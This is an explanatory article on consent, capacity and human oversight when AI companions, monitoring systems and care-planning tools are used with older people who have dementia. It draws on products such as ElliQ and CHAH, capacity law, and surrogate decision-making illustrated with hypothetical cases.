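# Consent and Human Oversight for AI Agents in Eldercare

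## AI systems in eldercare and the people who use them

Eldercare is the help that older people receive with daily life, at home or in an institution, from relatives and paid workers. AI systems now do parts of this work, such as providing company, monitoring for falls and signs of illness, and helping staff decide what care to give and record it. Many of the people who live with these systems have dementia, a lasting decline in memory, reasoning or other mental abilities, caused by disease, that interferes with daily life. A person with dementia may not understand what a device is, may forget having agreed to it, and may not know how to get rid of it. This makes consent difficult, because it is unclear whose agreement, if anyone's, makes it right to put such a system into that person's life. It also complicates human oversight, which is the ability of a responsible person to understand,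 check, correct and stop an AI system, because the person the system serves may be unable to do any of these things.

### Companions

An AI companion is a robot or software agent built for conversation or comfort. The best-known older ones do not converse. PARO, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, has sensors for touch, sound, light and position. When someone strokes it, it moves its head and flippers and makes seal noises. The Joy for All pets are simpler battery-powered cats and dogs that purr or bark in response to touch. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) describes both as therapeutic robots for reducing anxiety without drugs in older people with dementia, often in group care settings. Neither sends messages or reports to anyone, and a person who wants to stop using one can push it off her lap.

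ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small table lamp with a swivelling, faceless head, next to a touch screen. When its sensors detect that someone has come into the room, the head lights up and turns, and the device speaks first, with a greeting or a suggestion to stretch. It then carries on the conversation using several large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text to produce fluent replies (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026). It also stores personal details and brings them up later. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an 88-year-old widower in New York State who has had an ElliQ for about four years. His routine with it includes a morning greeting, games, online bingo with hundreds of other older people, and pictures of the Grand Canyon. Sometimes he has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. ElliQ is designed to speak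 first, and an article in the journal Generations gives memory trouble among users as one reason.

ElliQ's ability to take the initiative also makes it an AI agent, an AI system that takes actions for or around a person with some independence. According to Berlinger and colleagues, it tracks a user's medication on its own, can notify a caregiver if the user is not feeling well, and offers to set up phone or video calls. It cannot access or manage financial data, even when the user asks it to. A caregiver can suggest a goal, but ElliQ promotes it only after the user agrees. If the user has connected a health professional, that professional provides some goals, including medication instructions. Two of the paper's seven authors work for ElliQ's maker, so the paper is a good guide to how the company intends ElliQ to behave but a weaker guide to how it behaves in users' homes.

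All of this assumes that the user can understand a proposal and respond to it. ElliQ's maker states on the product's website that the device suits people aged 60 and over who spend most of the day alone, and that it is "not designed for those with severe cognitive impairment".

### Monitoring systems

A monitoring system uses cameras, microphones, radar or bed sensors, with software that interprets what a person is doing and alerts someone. The person doesn't have to press or wear anything. *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer* (Congdon, 2026) describes a Canadian example called CHAH. Optical sensors around the home follow movement, and a pad on the mattress measures sleep quality and body temperature. If the software detects a fall, or a stove left on, it alerts the medical team and the relatives. It also learns the person's habits and estimates the risk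 of future falls and infections. The company's founder described how the system handles urinary infections. Bathroom sensors, still in testing, count toilet flushes. If flushing is frequent and the person's temperature is slightly raised, the software sends an alert and people take over from there. A nurse visits within an hour and does a dipstick test, and antibiotics can arrive a couple of hours later.

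Much still depends on people after a monitoring device raises an alert. *AI打开养老新世界* (林 and 乐, 2026), an article in the business outlet Yicai, describes one such case in the Chinese city of Wuxi. The device used radar, which detects tiny body movements from reflected radio waves and can measure breathing and heart rate without taking a picture. At 1:10 a.m. on 16 February 2026, it signalled that an old woman had left her bed. A customer-service worker responded within three seconds, saw that nobody was near the device, and phoned the woman three times without an answer. At 1:15 the worker rang her family, who went over, found that she had slipped in the living room, and rang back at 1:26. An ambulance was called at 1:29. The radar accounted for only seconds of the nineteen minutes between the alert and the ambulance call. The rest depended on a worker being awake at a desk and relatives living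 close enough to get there quickly.

Guangzhou's city government monitors older people at home through their water and electricity use, without a sensor in the bedroom. Its software learns each household's normal use and raises an alarm when use stops for a long time or suddenly surges. When water ran for two hours in the home of a 76-year-old who lived alone, staff phoned and learned that the resident was staying with relatives and had left a tap dripping. The city's civil affairs bureau told 林 and 乐 that trips and hospital stays also set off false alarms, which take up the time of the neighbourhood workers who check them. Chen Xu, a sociologist at Wuhan University, pointed out that meter readings intrude least on a person's life but may come too late for a heart attack or a stroke.

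### Assistants for staff

Other systems produce advice or records for the people who give care. *Artificial intelligence in dementia care* (Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans, 2026) describes software that could find patterns in sensor data, such as night-time wandering, agitation or missed medication, and summarise them for a carer or clinician to use in planning. This could cut paperwork, but it could also mislead, because a language model can produce plausible but false sentences, and a reader who does not know the resident is unlikely to notice.

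The Dahua care home in Shanghai, which 林 and 乐 visited, runs all of these systems together. Radar at the bedheads and in the bathrooms tracks whether residents are in bed and how they breathe. Software packs medicines according to doctors' orders and shares residents' files between departments. The director, Yang Wei, said it had made discharge paperwork 50% more efficient. She also described a fully dependent 80-year-old resident whose smart bed reported an abnormal fatigue score. Staff took the resident to hospital, where doctors found complications in several organs, and the resident returned ten days later. This is one success reported by the director of a home that has spent tens of millions of yuan on the system, and it does not show how often the bed's readings are wrong.

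Dahua also has a talking companion robot that collects information about residents' daily lives, which the home uses to watch for danger and emotional trouble. ElliQ, another companion robot, has also taken on more monitoring. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* lists functions that the company added over the previous year: continuous scoring of how well the user manages everyday tasks, fall-risk assessments, and an alert to clinicians when a change in the person's condition calls for an examination. Berlinger and colleagues hold that health monitoring by a companion robot needs the user's permission. Someone's agreement in 2023 to have a companion does not cover the monitoring added later.

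### How far the systems have spread

Nobody has a good count of the older people who use AI tools, and Berlinger and colleagues note that no long-run datasets on this use exist yet. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that the nearest thing to a care robot that many older Americans own is still a smart speaker. Intuition Robotics says in *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) that its ElliQ device is in "thousands of homes" in the United States. Private buyers pay $250 to start and at least $40 a month. Wisconsin, Florida and New York provide it to selected groups, according to Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI*.

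In March 2026 Washington became the first state to pay for ElliQ through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, with no cap on the number of recipients. The state's Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS) classes the device as a "Smart Care Companion", which its *Roads to Community Living* defines as a remote support device that gives suggestions, cues and reminders for daily tasks and health. Recipients must belong to one of two long-term care programmes and receive their care in their own home. Funding had been the larger obstacle, because the state's rules for one of those programmes, Community First Choice, excluded assistive technology with recurring fees until November 2025, when DSHS's *WSR 25-21-065* (2025) removed that limit.

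Washington DSHS's *Community First Choice (CFC)* (2025) describes a programme for people who would otherwise need the level of care provided by a nursing home or similar institution. Dementia is common among such people, and the companion's maker excludes people with severe cognitive impairment. Someone therefore has to judge who is suitable, and reassess them as they decline. The same manual bars the programme's technology benefit from paying for video surveillance of a client, a rule that becomes harder to maintain as companions take on monitoring.

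Public bodies in East Asia have been active for longer. South Korean local governments have given Hyodol, a talking doll, to older people who live alone, and Japan has subsidised robots and sensors in its care homes for years. Guangzhou is extending its water and power alerts district by district to people who volunteer for them.

Most systems for people who already have dementia are at an earlier stage of development. A University of New Hampshire laboratory is testing a wheeled robot that rolls into the living room of a 59-year-old man with dementia and prompts him to exercise, eat lunch or drink water. UNH (2026) reported in September 2026 that home tests were under way. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that hospitals and care homes in France are trying out conversational robots. CHAH still serves only a small group of private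 clients. But people who start using a product designed for the mentally fit may later decline cognitively.

### What dementia changes

Dementia is a syndrome with many causes, most commonly Alzheimer's disease. Its course varies considerably, but clinicians divide it roughly into stages. For a person with dementia who lives with an AI system, memory, insight (awareness of one's own condition and its effects) and suggestibility (readiness to believe or accept something because someone else suggests it) all matter.

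People with mild dementia forget recent conversations and appointments but usually manage most of the day alone. Many know that something is wrong. They can say what a talking device is and argue about whether they want it, though they may need to hear the explanation more than once. They also become more open to suggestion, because someone who cannot remember yesterday has trouble contradicting a confident account of it.

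People with moderate dementia need help with dressing, meals or medicines, and may lose track of the date or mistake one relative for another. They often lose insight into their condition, so offers of help seem pointless or insulting. How a question is asked can determine their answer, and some people fill gaps in memory with events they sincerely believe happened but did not. People with severe dementia speak little and depend on others for nearly everything. The ideas of insight and persuasion apply much less at this stage. Tone of voice, touch and familiar sounds still affect them, and turning their head or pushing a hand away may be the clearest answer they can give.

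These stages describe averages over months. Ability also shifts from hour to hour, especially in dementia with Lewy bodies, which makes alertness rise and fall sharply. An infection, a bad night or a new drug can make anyone with dementia much worse for a while, and many people are more confused towards evening. A user who sensibly refused a reminder at ten in the morning may not know at six in the evening what is speaking to them. A person's stage alone is therefore not enough to determine whether they have capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time.

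### Home, care home and the parties involved

Who can step in depends on where the person lives. In a private home, the user is often alone with the device, and help comes only after an alert reaches a relative or a call centre. If an AI companion says something odd, no one else may hear it. A care home has staff in the building, but the provider chooses the equipment, often for a whole floor, and a resident cannot easily opt out of a radar unit on the bathroom wall. Microphones may also pick up neighbours and visitors who have not consented.

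The user and the family are the obvious parties, but they do not always want the same thing, and families differ among themselves. OPB's *Would you leave grandma with a companion robot* (2023) describes a woman in the Pacific Northwest who felt safe enough with an ElliQ companion robot and an alarm wristwatch to cancel her deposit on an assisted-living place near her daughter. Her son, who was living with her at the time, worried that the company knew when she slept and got up. Congdon reports that one family keen on CHAH held back because their mother had dementia and could not actively consent.

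Care workers deal with the user and the machine in person. Their employer, the provider, may be a care home or an agency that sends workers to private homes, and it needs to staff its shifts. The developer needs sales. Intuition Robotics, for example, advertises on its website more than 55 interactions per user per day and relationships that last over 600 days on average. The public payer wants care that costs less than a nursing home. Dor Skuler, the chief executive of Intuition Robotics, told Fierce Healthcare that to win over insurers the firm had to show a financial return as well as benefits to older people. He said that even one more year of independence would help the person and save the state money. He may well be right about many users, as long as staying at home is still good for them.

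A hypothetical case shows how these interests can diverge. Irene is a 78-year-old widow with mild dementia who lives alone. The state pays for her talking tabletop companion, which is much like ElliQ. She chose it herself after a demonstration and allowed it to notify her daughter if she felt ill. She enjoys its jokes and tells it to be quiet during the evening news.

Three years later, Irene's dementia is moderate. On good mornings she calls the companion "the lamp", but by evening she often mistakes its voice for her dead sister's. One day she unplugs it and tells a care worker that somebody is listening to her. The worker leaves it unplugged. Irene's daughter, who lives two hours away and could not keep her job without the notifications, plugs it back in at the weekend. The home care agency has dropped a morning visit because the companion now gives the medication reminder. The state is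 spending far less than a nursing home would cost. In the developer's figures, Irene appears to be a devoted user who talks to the device more than ever.

In the sixth year Irene, now with severe dementia, moves into a care home. The state stops paying for the device because it covers it only in private homes. The developer advises against use at her stage, and the staff do not want a microphone in a shared room. Yet at night Irene looks for the voice and settles when she hears it. Her daughter offers to pay the subscription, but Irene can no longer say whether she wants the device.

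## When a person with dementia can consent to an AI system

Consent is valid when it is informed, voluntary and given by someone with capacity. Suppose someone wants to put a new device in the home of Irene, the widow in the hypothetical case. Her agreement is informed if someone has told her, in words she can follow, what the device does. It is voluntary if she could refuse without anyone punishing her for it. *Ethical implications in using robots among older adults living with dementia* (Deusdad, 2024) lists the duty not to pressure people among the open issues in this field. Pressure is hard to identify within families. If Irene's daughter tells her that the alternative is a care home, she may be pressuring Irene or simply telling her the truth.

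### Tests of capacity

The best-known clinical account of capacity, by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, divides it into four abilities. Understanding means grasping the information, which a clinician can check by asking the person to explain it back. Appreciation means recognising that the information applies to oneself. Reasoning means comparing the options and their consequences in light of what one cares about. Expressing a choice means making a decision known and keeping to it long enough for others to act on it. Someone can have one ability without another. For example, a man who fell twice last week may be able to explain what a fall detector is for but be certain that he never falls.

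In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* uses a slightly different list. A person cannot make a decision if she is unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision by any means. Retaining it for a short time can be enough. She counts as understanding the information if she can follow a plain explanation or a picture, even if a brochure confuses her. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding.

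The Act does not list appreciation separately, so an assessor would have to treat the man's certainty that he doesn't fall as a failure to use or weigh the fact that he does. The assessor would need to take care, because "I don't fall" and "I would rather fall than have people watch me" lead to the same refusal. The first is a mistake about the facts, but the second is a preference that a person with full capacity may hold.

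A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself determine whether a person can consent to an AI system. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* describe the test of capacity as "functional", meaning that it concerns how the person makes the decision. Section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* rules out a finding of incapacity based merely on someone's age, appearance or condition. Families often underestimate a person's ability to understand monitoring technology. *Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that found this among the adult children of people who received delivered meals. Most of the children planned to give their parents little part in the decision.

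### What the person has to understand

Irene needs to know that the voice comes from a machine, even if it remembers her sister's name, but she doesn't need to know how a language model works. She needs to know what the device records, including when she is not talking to it, and whether her daughter, the care agency or the company sees the record. She should know that it can be wrong. It may miss a fall, and Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues point out that most early-detection systems produce probabilities rather than diagnoses, so a warning about her health is usually an estimate of risk. She also needs to know that updates can change what the device does.

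Lastly, Irene needs to know that she can refuse the device, now or later, and what help she would get instead. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reports that older people in earlier studies wanted to be able to switch such agents off, disable unprompted features such as exercise reminders, and control which data reached their doctors. If Irene would lose her morning visit from a care worker by refusing the device, she has little choice even with an off switch.

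Buyers of consumer devices normally get these facts, if at all, from a long on-screen agreement. *Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?* (Simon, Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes a Wi-Fi company that got 22,000 people to accept terms requiring 1,000 hours of community service, including toilet cleaning. Device makers may also bundle functions, so that a user who wants music and weather forecasts has to accept recording too. Accepting terms in this way is not meaningful consent, whether or not the user has dementia.

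There is little direct evidence on whether a better explanation works for people with cognitive impairment. The closest evidence comes from Let's Talk Tech, a web application that Berridge and colleagues tested with people who had mild Alzheimer's disease and the relatives who supported them. It explains location tracking, home sensors, web cameras and AI companion robots in short sentences, with an option to hear them read aloud. It gives the benefits and risks of each, offers alternatives that need no technology, and records what the person with dementia wants. The researchers invited 110 people, and 29 pairs finished. Eleven people did not take part because their relatives thought the dementia was too advanced.

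All 29 pairs worked through the four topics without a researcher present. Of the 25 people with dementia who rated the wording, 17 found it very clear and eight somewhat clear. Some participants remained unsure what a companion robot could do. In interviews about four days later on average, six people with dementia could not remember the application well enough to say how easy it was to use. Two relatives said that their partners had in fact reached a middle stage of dementia, and both partners had trouble following the content.

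The results on understanding are encouraging but weak. *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* (Berridge, Turner and Liu, 2022) reported that people with dementia felt they understood the technologies significantly better after using the tool, though their relatives gained more on several measures. *Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) reported that relatives improved on all four technologies and people with Alzheimer's on two. The pilot had no comparison group, and people may feel they understand a camera without being able to explain who can watch the pictures. Veeva's *The Let's Talk Tech tool to support decision making about technology use* describes a randomised trial with 120 pairs that compares the tool with usual care.

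There is better evidence on consent to research. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* describes an experiment in which a one-page memory aid improved understanding, as measured by a structured capacity interview, among people with very mild to moderate Alzheimer's. Placing a similar page beside a companion robot would cost almost nothing.

### Three requests to Irene

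On a good morning in the third year, Irene, who has moderate dementia, probably has capacity to decide whether to have a robot cat. Her daughter brings one, puts it on the table and strokes it until it purrs. Irene has to understand that it is a battery-powered toy and that she can have it or not. She needs little memory because the cat is in front of her. Appreciation here means seeing that the cat is for her, and reasoning may only mean deciding whether she likes it. She can express her choice by stroking the cat or pushing it away. If she thinks it is alive, she has misunderstood the offer, but she can still end the arrangement herself at any moment.

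The daughter then proposes a camera in the bedroom. Irene knows what a camera is, but she also has to understand that it will film her undressing and that her daughter can look at the pictures from two hours away. Appreciation is harder, because she must recognize that the camera will still be there tonight, when she has forgotten this conversation. An assessor could ask her what it will see when she gets ready for bed. Reasoning requires her to weigh her privacy against the chance that someone finds her sooner after a fall, and to compare the camera with less intrusive devices. *Views and experiences on the use of voice assistants* (Salai, Kirton and colleagues, 2022) includes an interview with a relative whose voice assistant announces in the living room that "Ben is getting up out of bed", so nobody has to watch Ben on a screen. If a sensor like this would be enough for Irene, she should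 hear about it before she agrees to a camera.

The last request is for an agent that manages her tablets and tells her daughter about missed doses. A care professional told Salai and colleagues about a real case. A woman's relatives phoned every day to remind her to take her medication, and she told them she had taken it when she had not. The service gave her a voice assistant with a screen, and her family now watches by video as she swallows the tablets. The professional said the family was relieved but did not report what the woman thought.

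Irene may well understand both the reminder and the message to her daughter. But she is unlikely to appreciate that they apply to her, because she is sure that she takes every tablet. Her apparent consent, "Tell my daughter if you like, there'll be nothing to tell," rests on that false belief. She would also need to weigh the chance that the agent may wrongly report a dose as missed, and that a run of missed doses could start a conversation about moving out. The request also involves two decisions. Irene might accept the reminders and refuse the messages, and a single question about "the medication system" would not reveal that.

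Another person might find the three requests difficult in a different order. A retired nurse with the same diagnosis could understand medicines well but be confused by a camera connected to the internet. *"Let's Talk Tech" in the Algorithmic Age* (Berridge and Turner, 2024) reports that people's preferences in the Let's Talk Tech pilot varied widely from one technology to the next. There is also no exact point at which understanding becomes sufficient. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* sets out to revise the account of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who concede that any such threshold can look arbitrary and tie it to the purpose of the act.

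### Why one agreement is not enough

Even if Irene had full capacity and understood everything about her companion on the day it arrived, she agreed when she could still change her mind. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) describes how a robot that begins by giving someone memory training may later observe the person and share information with a caregiver. This change would come when the user is least able to object. Simon and colleagues note that a company may also change how it uses the data merely by notifying the user, who by then may lack the capacity to agree.

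She may also forget that the device is listening, but forgetting does not by itself cancel consent. In *Participation of persons living with dementia in research*, researchers judged a man's decision to give an interview valid although he sometimes forgot it and seemed to confuse the interview with a memory test. He had happily told his daughter that he would take part in "some research", and he thanked the interviewer afterwards. But an interviewer is visible and soon leaves, while a microphone can stay for years, and someone who has forgotten it cannot decide to switch it off.

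Asking again is the obvious remedy, but repeated questions may tire or frighten people. Someone who hears every morning that a machine is recording her may conclude that she is being spied on. There is some evidence for this concern. *Intelligent Sensing Technologies for the Diagnosis, Monitoring and Therapy of Alzheimer's Disease* mentions a test of medicine reminders with three patients, one of whom left because the reminders caused agitation. About half the pairs in the Let's Talk Tech pilot felt some discomfort, in some cases because the subject raised fears of becoming a burden, though all of them said it was worth it. The researcher noticed that some people with dementia tired after 30 to 35 minutes of questions.

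Asking for consent seems to work better when the question is short and about something within reach. *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement* describes a specialist dementia ward where researchers invited patients on 195 occasions to use a comforting device called HUG, a table with projected games or a virtual-reality program. Patients agreed on 182 occasions (93%), and the researchers recorded no adverse events during use. Most sessions involved people with moderate dementia. None of these devices was an AI agent, and the high rate of agreement may partly reflect a habit of going along with staff. Still, the study is evidence that asking each time is feasible when the question is simple and the activity ends soon.

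### Process consent

Jan Dewing, a nursing researcher, developed a method called process consent for research with people who have dementia. The researcher first learns about the person's life and, in the modified version in *Living restricted lives*, how the person usually shows agreement, contentment and distress. The researcher then establishes the basis for consent by assessing whether the person has capacity to make this decision. In *Providing appropriate health and social care for people with dementia*, researchers interviewing prisoners with suspected dementia applied the Mental Capacity Act test at this step. Next, the researcher explains the study, seeks an initial agreement, and keeps checking that the agreement still holds. The protocol in *Exploring the experiences of people living with dementia in Dementia Friendly Communities* requires a check at the beginning and end of each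 part of the data collection. Finally, the researcher gives feedback and support, for example by telling staff that something upset the person.

The same steps would work with a companion robot. A care worker who knows that Irene folds her arms when she wants to be left alone can ask her in the morning whether to have the lamp on, and switch it off if she folds her arms. Once Irene no longer meets the test of capacity, her nod is assent rather than consent, and a surrogate has to decide for her. This will be common in care homes. *Moving beyond 'safety' versus 'autonomy'* studied monitoring technologies there and used Dewing's process because staff and relatives advised that the vast majority of residents lacked the capacity to give informed written consent. That advice concerned taking part in the study, but it is hard to believe that many of these residents could have validly consented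 to the monitoring itself.

Process consent takes time and skill. Even the trained researchers surveyed in *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research* found it difficult to manage capacity that fluctuates during a study. Kubota and colleagues propose that a robot itself ask for consent at intervals and answer questions, and that the person be able to withdraw in words or through signs of distress. Simon and colleagues suggest showing a visible sign whenever monitoring is on and regularly offering to turn it off. Most people in the Let's Talk Tech pilot wanted to know about any monitoring and to be able to pause it.

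A talking device could patiently ask Irene for consent at little cost, but its maker earns money from continued use and would choose the wording of the question. The device can reasonably remind her that it is on and offer to stop. But when an update adds a function, or her record goes to someone new, a person who does not work for the maker should explain the change and ask her.

### Agents that assess the user's mind

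An agent that talks with someone every day also gathers evidence about how her mind is working. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an agent can learn when it asks openly. The study's voice agent ran on Claude 3.5, which newer language models have since overtaken. It interviewed patients at a neurology clinic about some thirty topics, including memory, movement and changes in personality, and waited five to ten seconds before speaking so that people had time to search for words. The team interviewed 35 people, rewrote the questions after the first five and analysed the other 30, whose average age was 72. Eighteen of the 30 came with a relative or another person who knew them well.

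A dementia specialist who had not seen the agent's interviews interviewed the patients later the same day or within three months. Both transcripts could be compared for 25 patients, and a neurologist and a second reader used them to decide which of 32 symptoms were present. The agent detected 83.5% of the symptoms that were present and recorded no absent symptom as present. The comparison was not fully independent, because the readers used the agent's own transcripts to decide which symptoms were present. Detection rates for single symptoms ranged from 40% to 100%, based on very small numbers. The study measured how well the agent drew out symptoms and did not test whether it could diagnose dementia.

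The agent's interviews took a median of 46 minutes, against 25 for the specialists' history-taking. Eleven of the 30 interviews ended early, seven of them because the agent mistook something in the conversation for a request to stop. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. The 19 people who filled in the questionnaire were mostly positive, and one liked not having "the pressure of answering questions with a person". Some relatives held back in front of the patient and later told the specialist what they had left out. The team therefore plans to interview relatives separately by phone, which should produce franker accounts. The patient's consent would then also have to cover what a relative tells the agent when the patient is not there.

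All the participants gave informed consent. They had come to a clinic about their memory, and they learned both during the consent process and from the agent that no clinician would review the transcript immediately. A home setting has no such cues that a conversation is an assessment. Breithaupt and colleagues also describe existing chatbots that discuss the news with people and evaluate their replies for signs of cognitive impairment. A user could enjoy such a chat without suspecting that it was a test, and the same could happen with ElliQ's scoring of everyday tasks.

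Agreeing to use an AI system for company does not include agreeing to let it monitor for cognitive decline, which has a different purpose and different consequences. Simon and colleagues imagine a 77-year-old woman whose smart speaker compares her speech with her past speech and that of other users, and alerts her daughter to changes. In a clinic, she would know that someone was testing her and could refuse. At home, a report that she is declining could help justify guardianship, under which she might lose the right to manage her property, vote or choose where to live. The report might also be wrong, since someone who cannot hear the device may seem confused.

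There are still good reasons to offer assessment. Simon and colleagues point out that people hide their difficulties out of embarrassment or fear, that relatives put off raising the subject, and that a short appointment can miss a slow decline. These reasons do not justify hiding assessment inside a companion. Asking about it separately, and giving it its own switch, would keep most of the benefit. The question has to come early because, as Simon and colleagues observe, valid consent must precede the decline that the tool is meant to find, and the decline may have begun before anyone asks.

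Even with a separate switch, a companion has to estimate how much its user can follow to work well, or it will talk too fast and remind her of the wrong things. Irene's agreement to conversation plausibly covers an estimate that the device uses to slow down and then discards, but it does not cover a stored score or a message to her daughter. Kubota and colleagues suggest that a robot's long-term observations could help clinicians assess a person's competence. If clinicians used the companion's records this way, the records could contribute to a finding that Irene lacks the capacity to refuse the companion.

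## Consent given by a relative or guardian

If Irene lacks the capacity to decide about a device, somebody else has to decide for her. In England and Wales, being next of kin gives a relative no general power to consent for another adult, though Irene's daughter will probably assume it does. The daughter can consent only if Irene, while she still had capacity, gave her a lasting power of attorney covering health and welfare, or if the Court of Protection has appointed her as a deputy. Otherwise the people caring for Irene act in her best interests under the Mental Capacity Act. They must consult the daughter where practicable, but they do not need her permission.

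A surrogate is a person with authority to decide for someone who lacks capacity. *Surrogate Decision Making*, a review for healthcare providers, traces that authority to agency, an English common-law concept that lets one person act for another. An ordinary agent loses the power to act when the person who granted it loses capacity, which is when someone with dementia needs an agent. Legislatures therefore created powers of attorney that remain valid after that loss. Many American states also list the relatives who may consent to medical treatment when nobody holds such a power, and courts can appoint a guardian. A talking robot bought online is not clearly medical treatment, so a son who sets one up in his mother's house may have no legal authority to do so, and probably nobody will check whether he does.

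Institutions face more formal demands. *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?* reports guidance that hospital staff should seek consent from an attorney or deputy when a patient cannot consent to monitoring technology, and should never apply it to a whole ward as a blanket measure. For English care homes, HCPA's *Updated guidance on CCTV surveillance cameras in care settings* calls for a capacity assessment and a best-interests decision for each resident who cannot consent to cameras. A home that fits radar to every bathroom on a floor would have to do this paperwork separately for each resident who cannot consent.

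### A camera for a private man

American medical ethics usually gives surrogates three standards to apply in order. If the person left a clear decision that covers the case, the surrogate follows it. If not, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, choosing what the person would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about the person to judge that, the surrogate uses the best interests standard, choosing what is best for the person overall. English law has a single best-interests test, but it requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and to look for a less restrictive option.

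The order matters most when substituted judgement and best interests give opposite answers. Suppose Leonard, who is 83 and has moderate dementia, has a single room in a care home. He has fallen four times in two months, always at night, and the last time he lay with a broken wrist until the morning round. The staff have tried a lower bed, a night light and a bed sensor, but the sensor kept raising false alarms because Leonard likes to sit on the edge of the mattress for an hour at a time. The home proposes a camera above the bed, with software that detects falls and shows the picture to a worker. Leonard's son, Paul, holds a lasting power of attorney and must decide whether to consent.

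Leonard was always private. He undressed behind a locked door throughout his marriage, and when his sister's care home put up cameras, he told Paul that he would rather lie on the floor. Substituted judgement therefore favours refusing the camera. If best interests means Leonard's welfare from now on, it favours accepting the camera, because he would probably never notice it and another night on the floor could kill him.

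Paul should not read too much into his father's remark, which Leonard made when he walked well and was talking about somebody else. Under substituted judgement, Paul has to decide what Leonard would have chosen if he had known that he would have dementia and fall four times in two months, rather than what he wanted for his life as it was ten years ago. Paul also has to work out exactly what his father disliked. If Leonard hated being seen undressed, he might have tolerated software that turned the picture into a stick figure and showed it only after a fall, but he would not have if he hated being watched at all.

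If Paul still concludes that his father would have refused, the camera stays off under the American order. Under English law Paul could agree to it, but he would need to explain why the falls outweigh what Leonard cared about. The argument for following the American order here is that a man can lose his privacy without noticing, and a standard based only on what he now feels would always give that loss no weight. The argument against it is that Leonard would suffer broken bones because of a principle he no longer remembers. A less intrusive device that worked would be better than either answer, and Paul should ask for one before he signs.

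### How well surrogates know the person

Defenders of surrogate consent usually argue that the relative knows what the person would want, wants what is good for the person, and understands the system well enough to judge it. If all three claims are true, her agreement is a reasonable substitute for the person's own.

Researchers have most thoroughly tested the claim that surrogates know what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which surrogates predicted which treatments a patient would want in imagined illnesses, and researchers compared the predictions with the patients' own answers. Across 2,595 surrogate-patient pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient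 had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

These studies concerned treatment near the end of life, so the 68% figure does not carry over to cameras or companions. Relatives might guess better about a camera, since Paul has seen his father lock doors for fifty years but has never seen him make a decision about a ventilator. They might also guess worse, because families talk about resuscitation more often than about radar monitoring. A daughter who leaves her mother out of decisions about monitoring while her mother can still answer will have to guess her mother's wishes later.

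One defence of surrogates does not depend on their accuracy. Irene may want her daughter to decide, even knowing that her daughter will sometimes get it wrong, because she trusts her and prefers a relative to a stranger. This is a good reason to respect an attorney whom Irene chose, but a weaker reason to respect whichever relative comes first on a statutory list.

### Whose interests the decision serves

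Irene's daughter could not keep her job without the companion's notifications. There is nothing shameful in that, and Irene might well have put up with the device for her daughter's sake, in which case substituted judgement can take the daughter's need into account. But the daughter benefits from consenting on Irene's behalf. The care agency that advises the daughter also benefits if the device lets it drop a visit.

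Guilt and hope can influence a surrogate as much as convenience. HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* describes a 2011 review by David Wendler and Annette Rid of 40 studies, covering 2,854 people who had made treatment decisions for incapacitated adults. Many suffered emotionally for months and sometimes for years. According to MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill*, research found that surrogates interpreted doctors' forecasts too optimistically, which can lead to decisions that serve the surrogate rather than the patient's values. These studies did not cover decisions about cameras, but relatives probably feel a similar pressure to consent to monitoring. If Paul refuses a camera and Leonard dies in a fall, Paul will ask himself for years why he refused. He is less likely to regret agreeing to a camera that films Leonard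 undressing every night for the rest of his life, because no single event would prompt that regret.

Carers' views on safety and privacy fit this suspicion, but the studies are small. In *Dementia Caregivers' Ethical Considerations of Home-Monitoring Assistive Robots in Dementia Care*, Wang, LaRoche and colleagues (2023) held a focus group and a follow-up interview with seven carers who had tried out a home-monitoring robot. The carers' need for safety outweighed their concern about privacy. They also thought that people with dementia should have a say in the technology used for their own care, and they disagreed about cameras and where to put sensors. Because all seven had been willing to try the robot, the group probably didn't include anyone strongly opposed to the idea.

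Green, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*, surveyed more people online in 2023: 90 relatives and friends who gave care, 11 paid carers, four managers or other providers, and 11 people with dementia. Another 100 people began the survey but didn't finish it. Respondents accepted camera monitoring when it made the person safer or helped a robot adapt to the person. The cameras used infrared or tracked only the outline of the body, so the survey provides little evidence about ordinary video. Relatives and friends outnumbered people with dementia by about eight to one, and the respondents with dementia probably had mild cases, since they could complete a long online questionnaire. Neither study compared carers' answers with those of the people they looked after, so neither can show whether surrogates give up more of a person's privacy than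 that person would.

### What surrogates understand, and who checks

A surrogate needs to know everything about a device that the person they are deciding for would have needed to know. Relatives' gains in the Let's Talk Tech pilot suggest that they do not start out with this knowledge, and a family buying a companion device usually learns about it from the company selling it. A surrogate's consent also goes out of date when an update adds a function, just as the person's own would.

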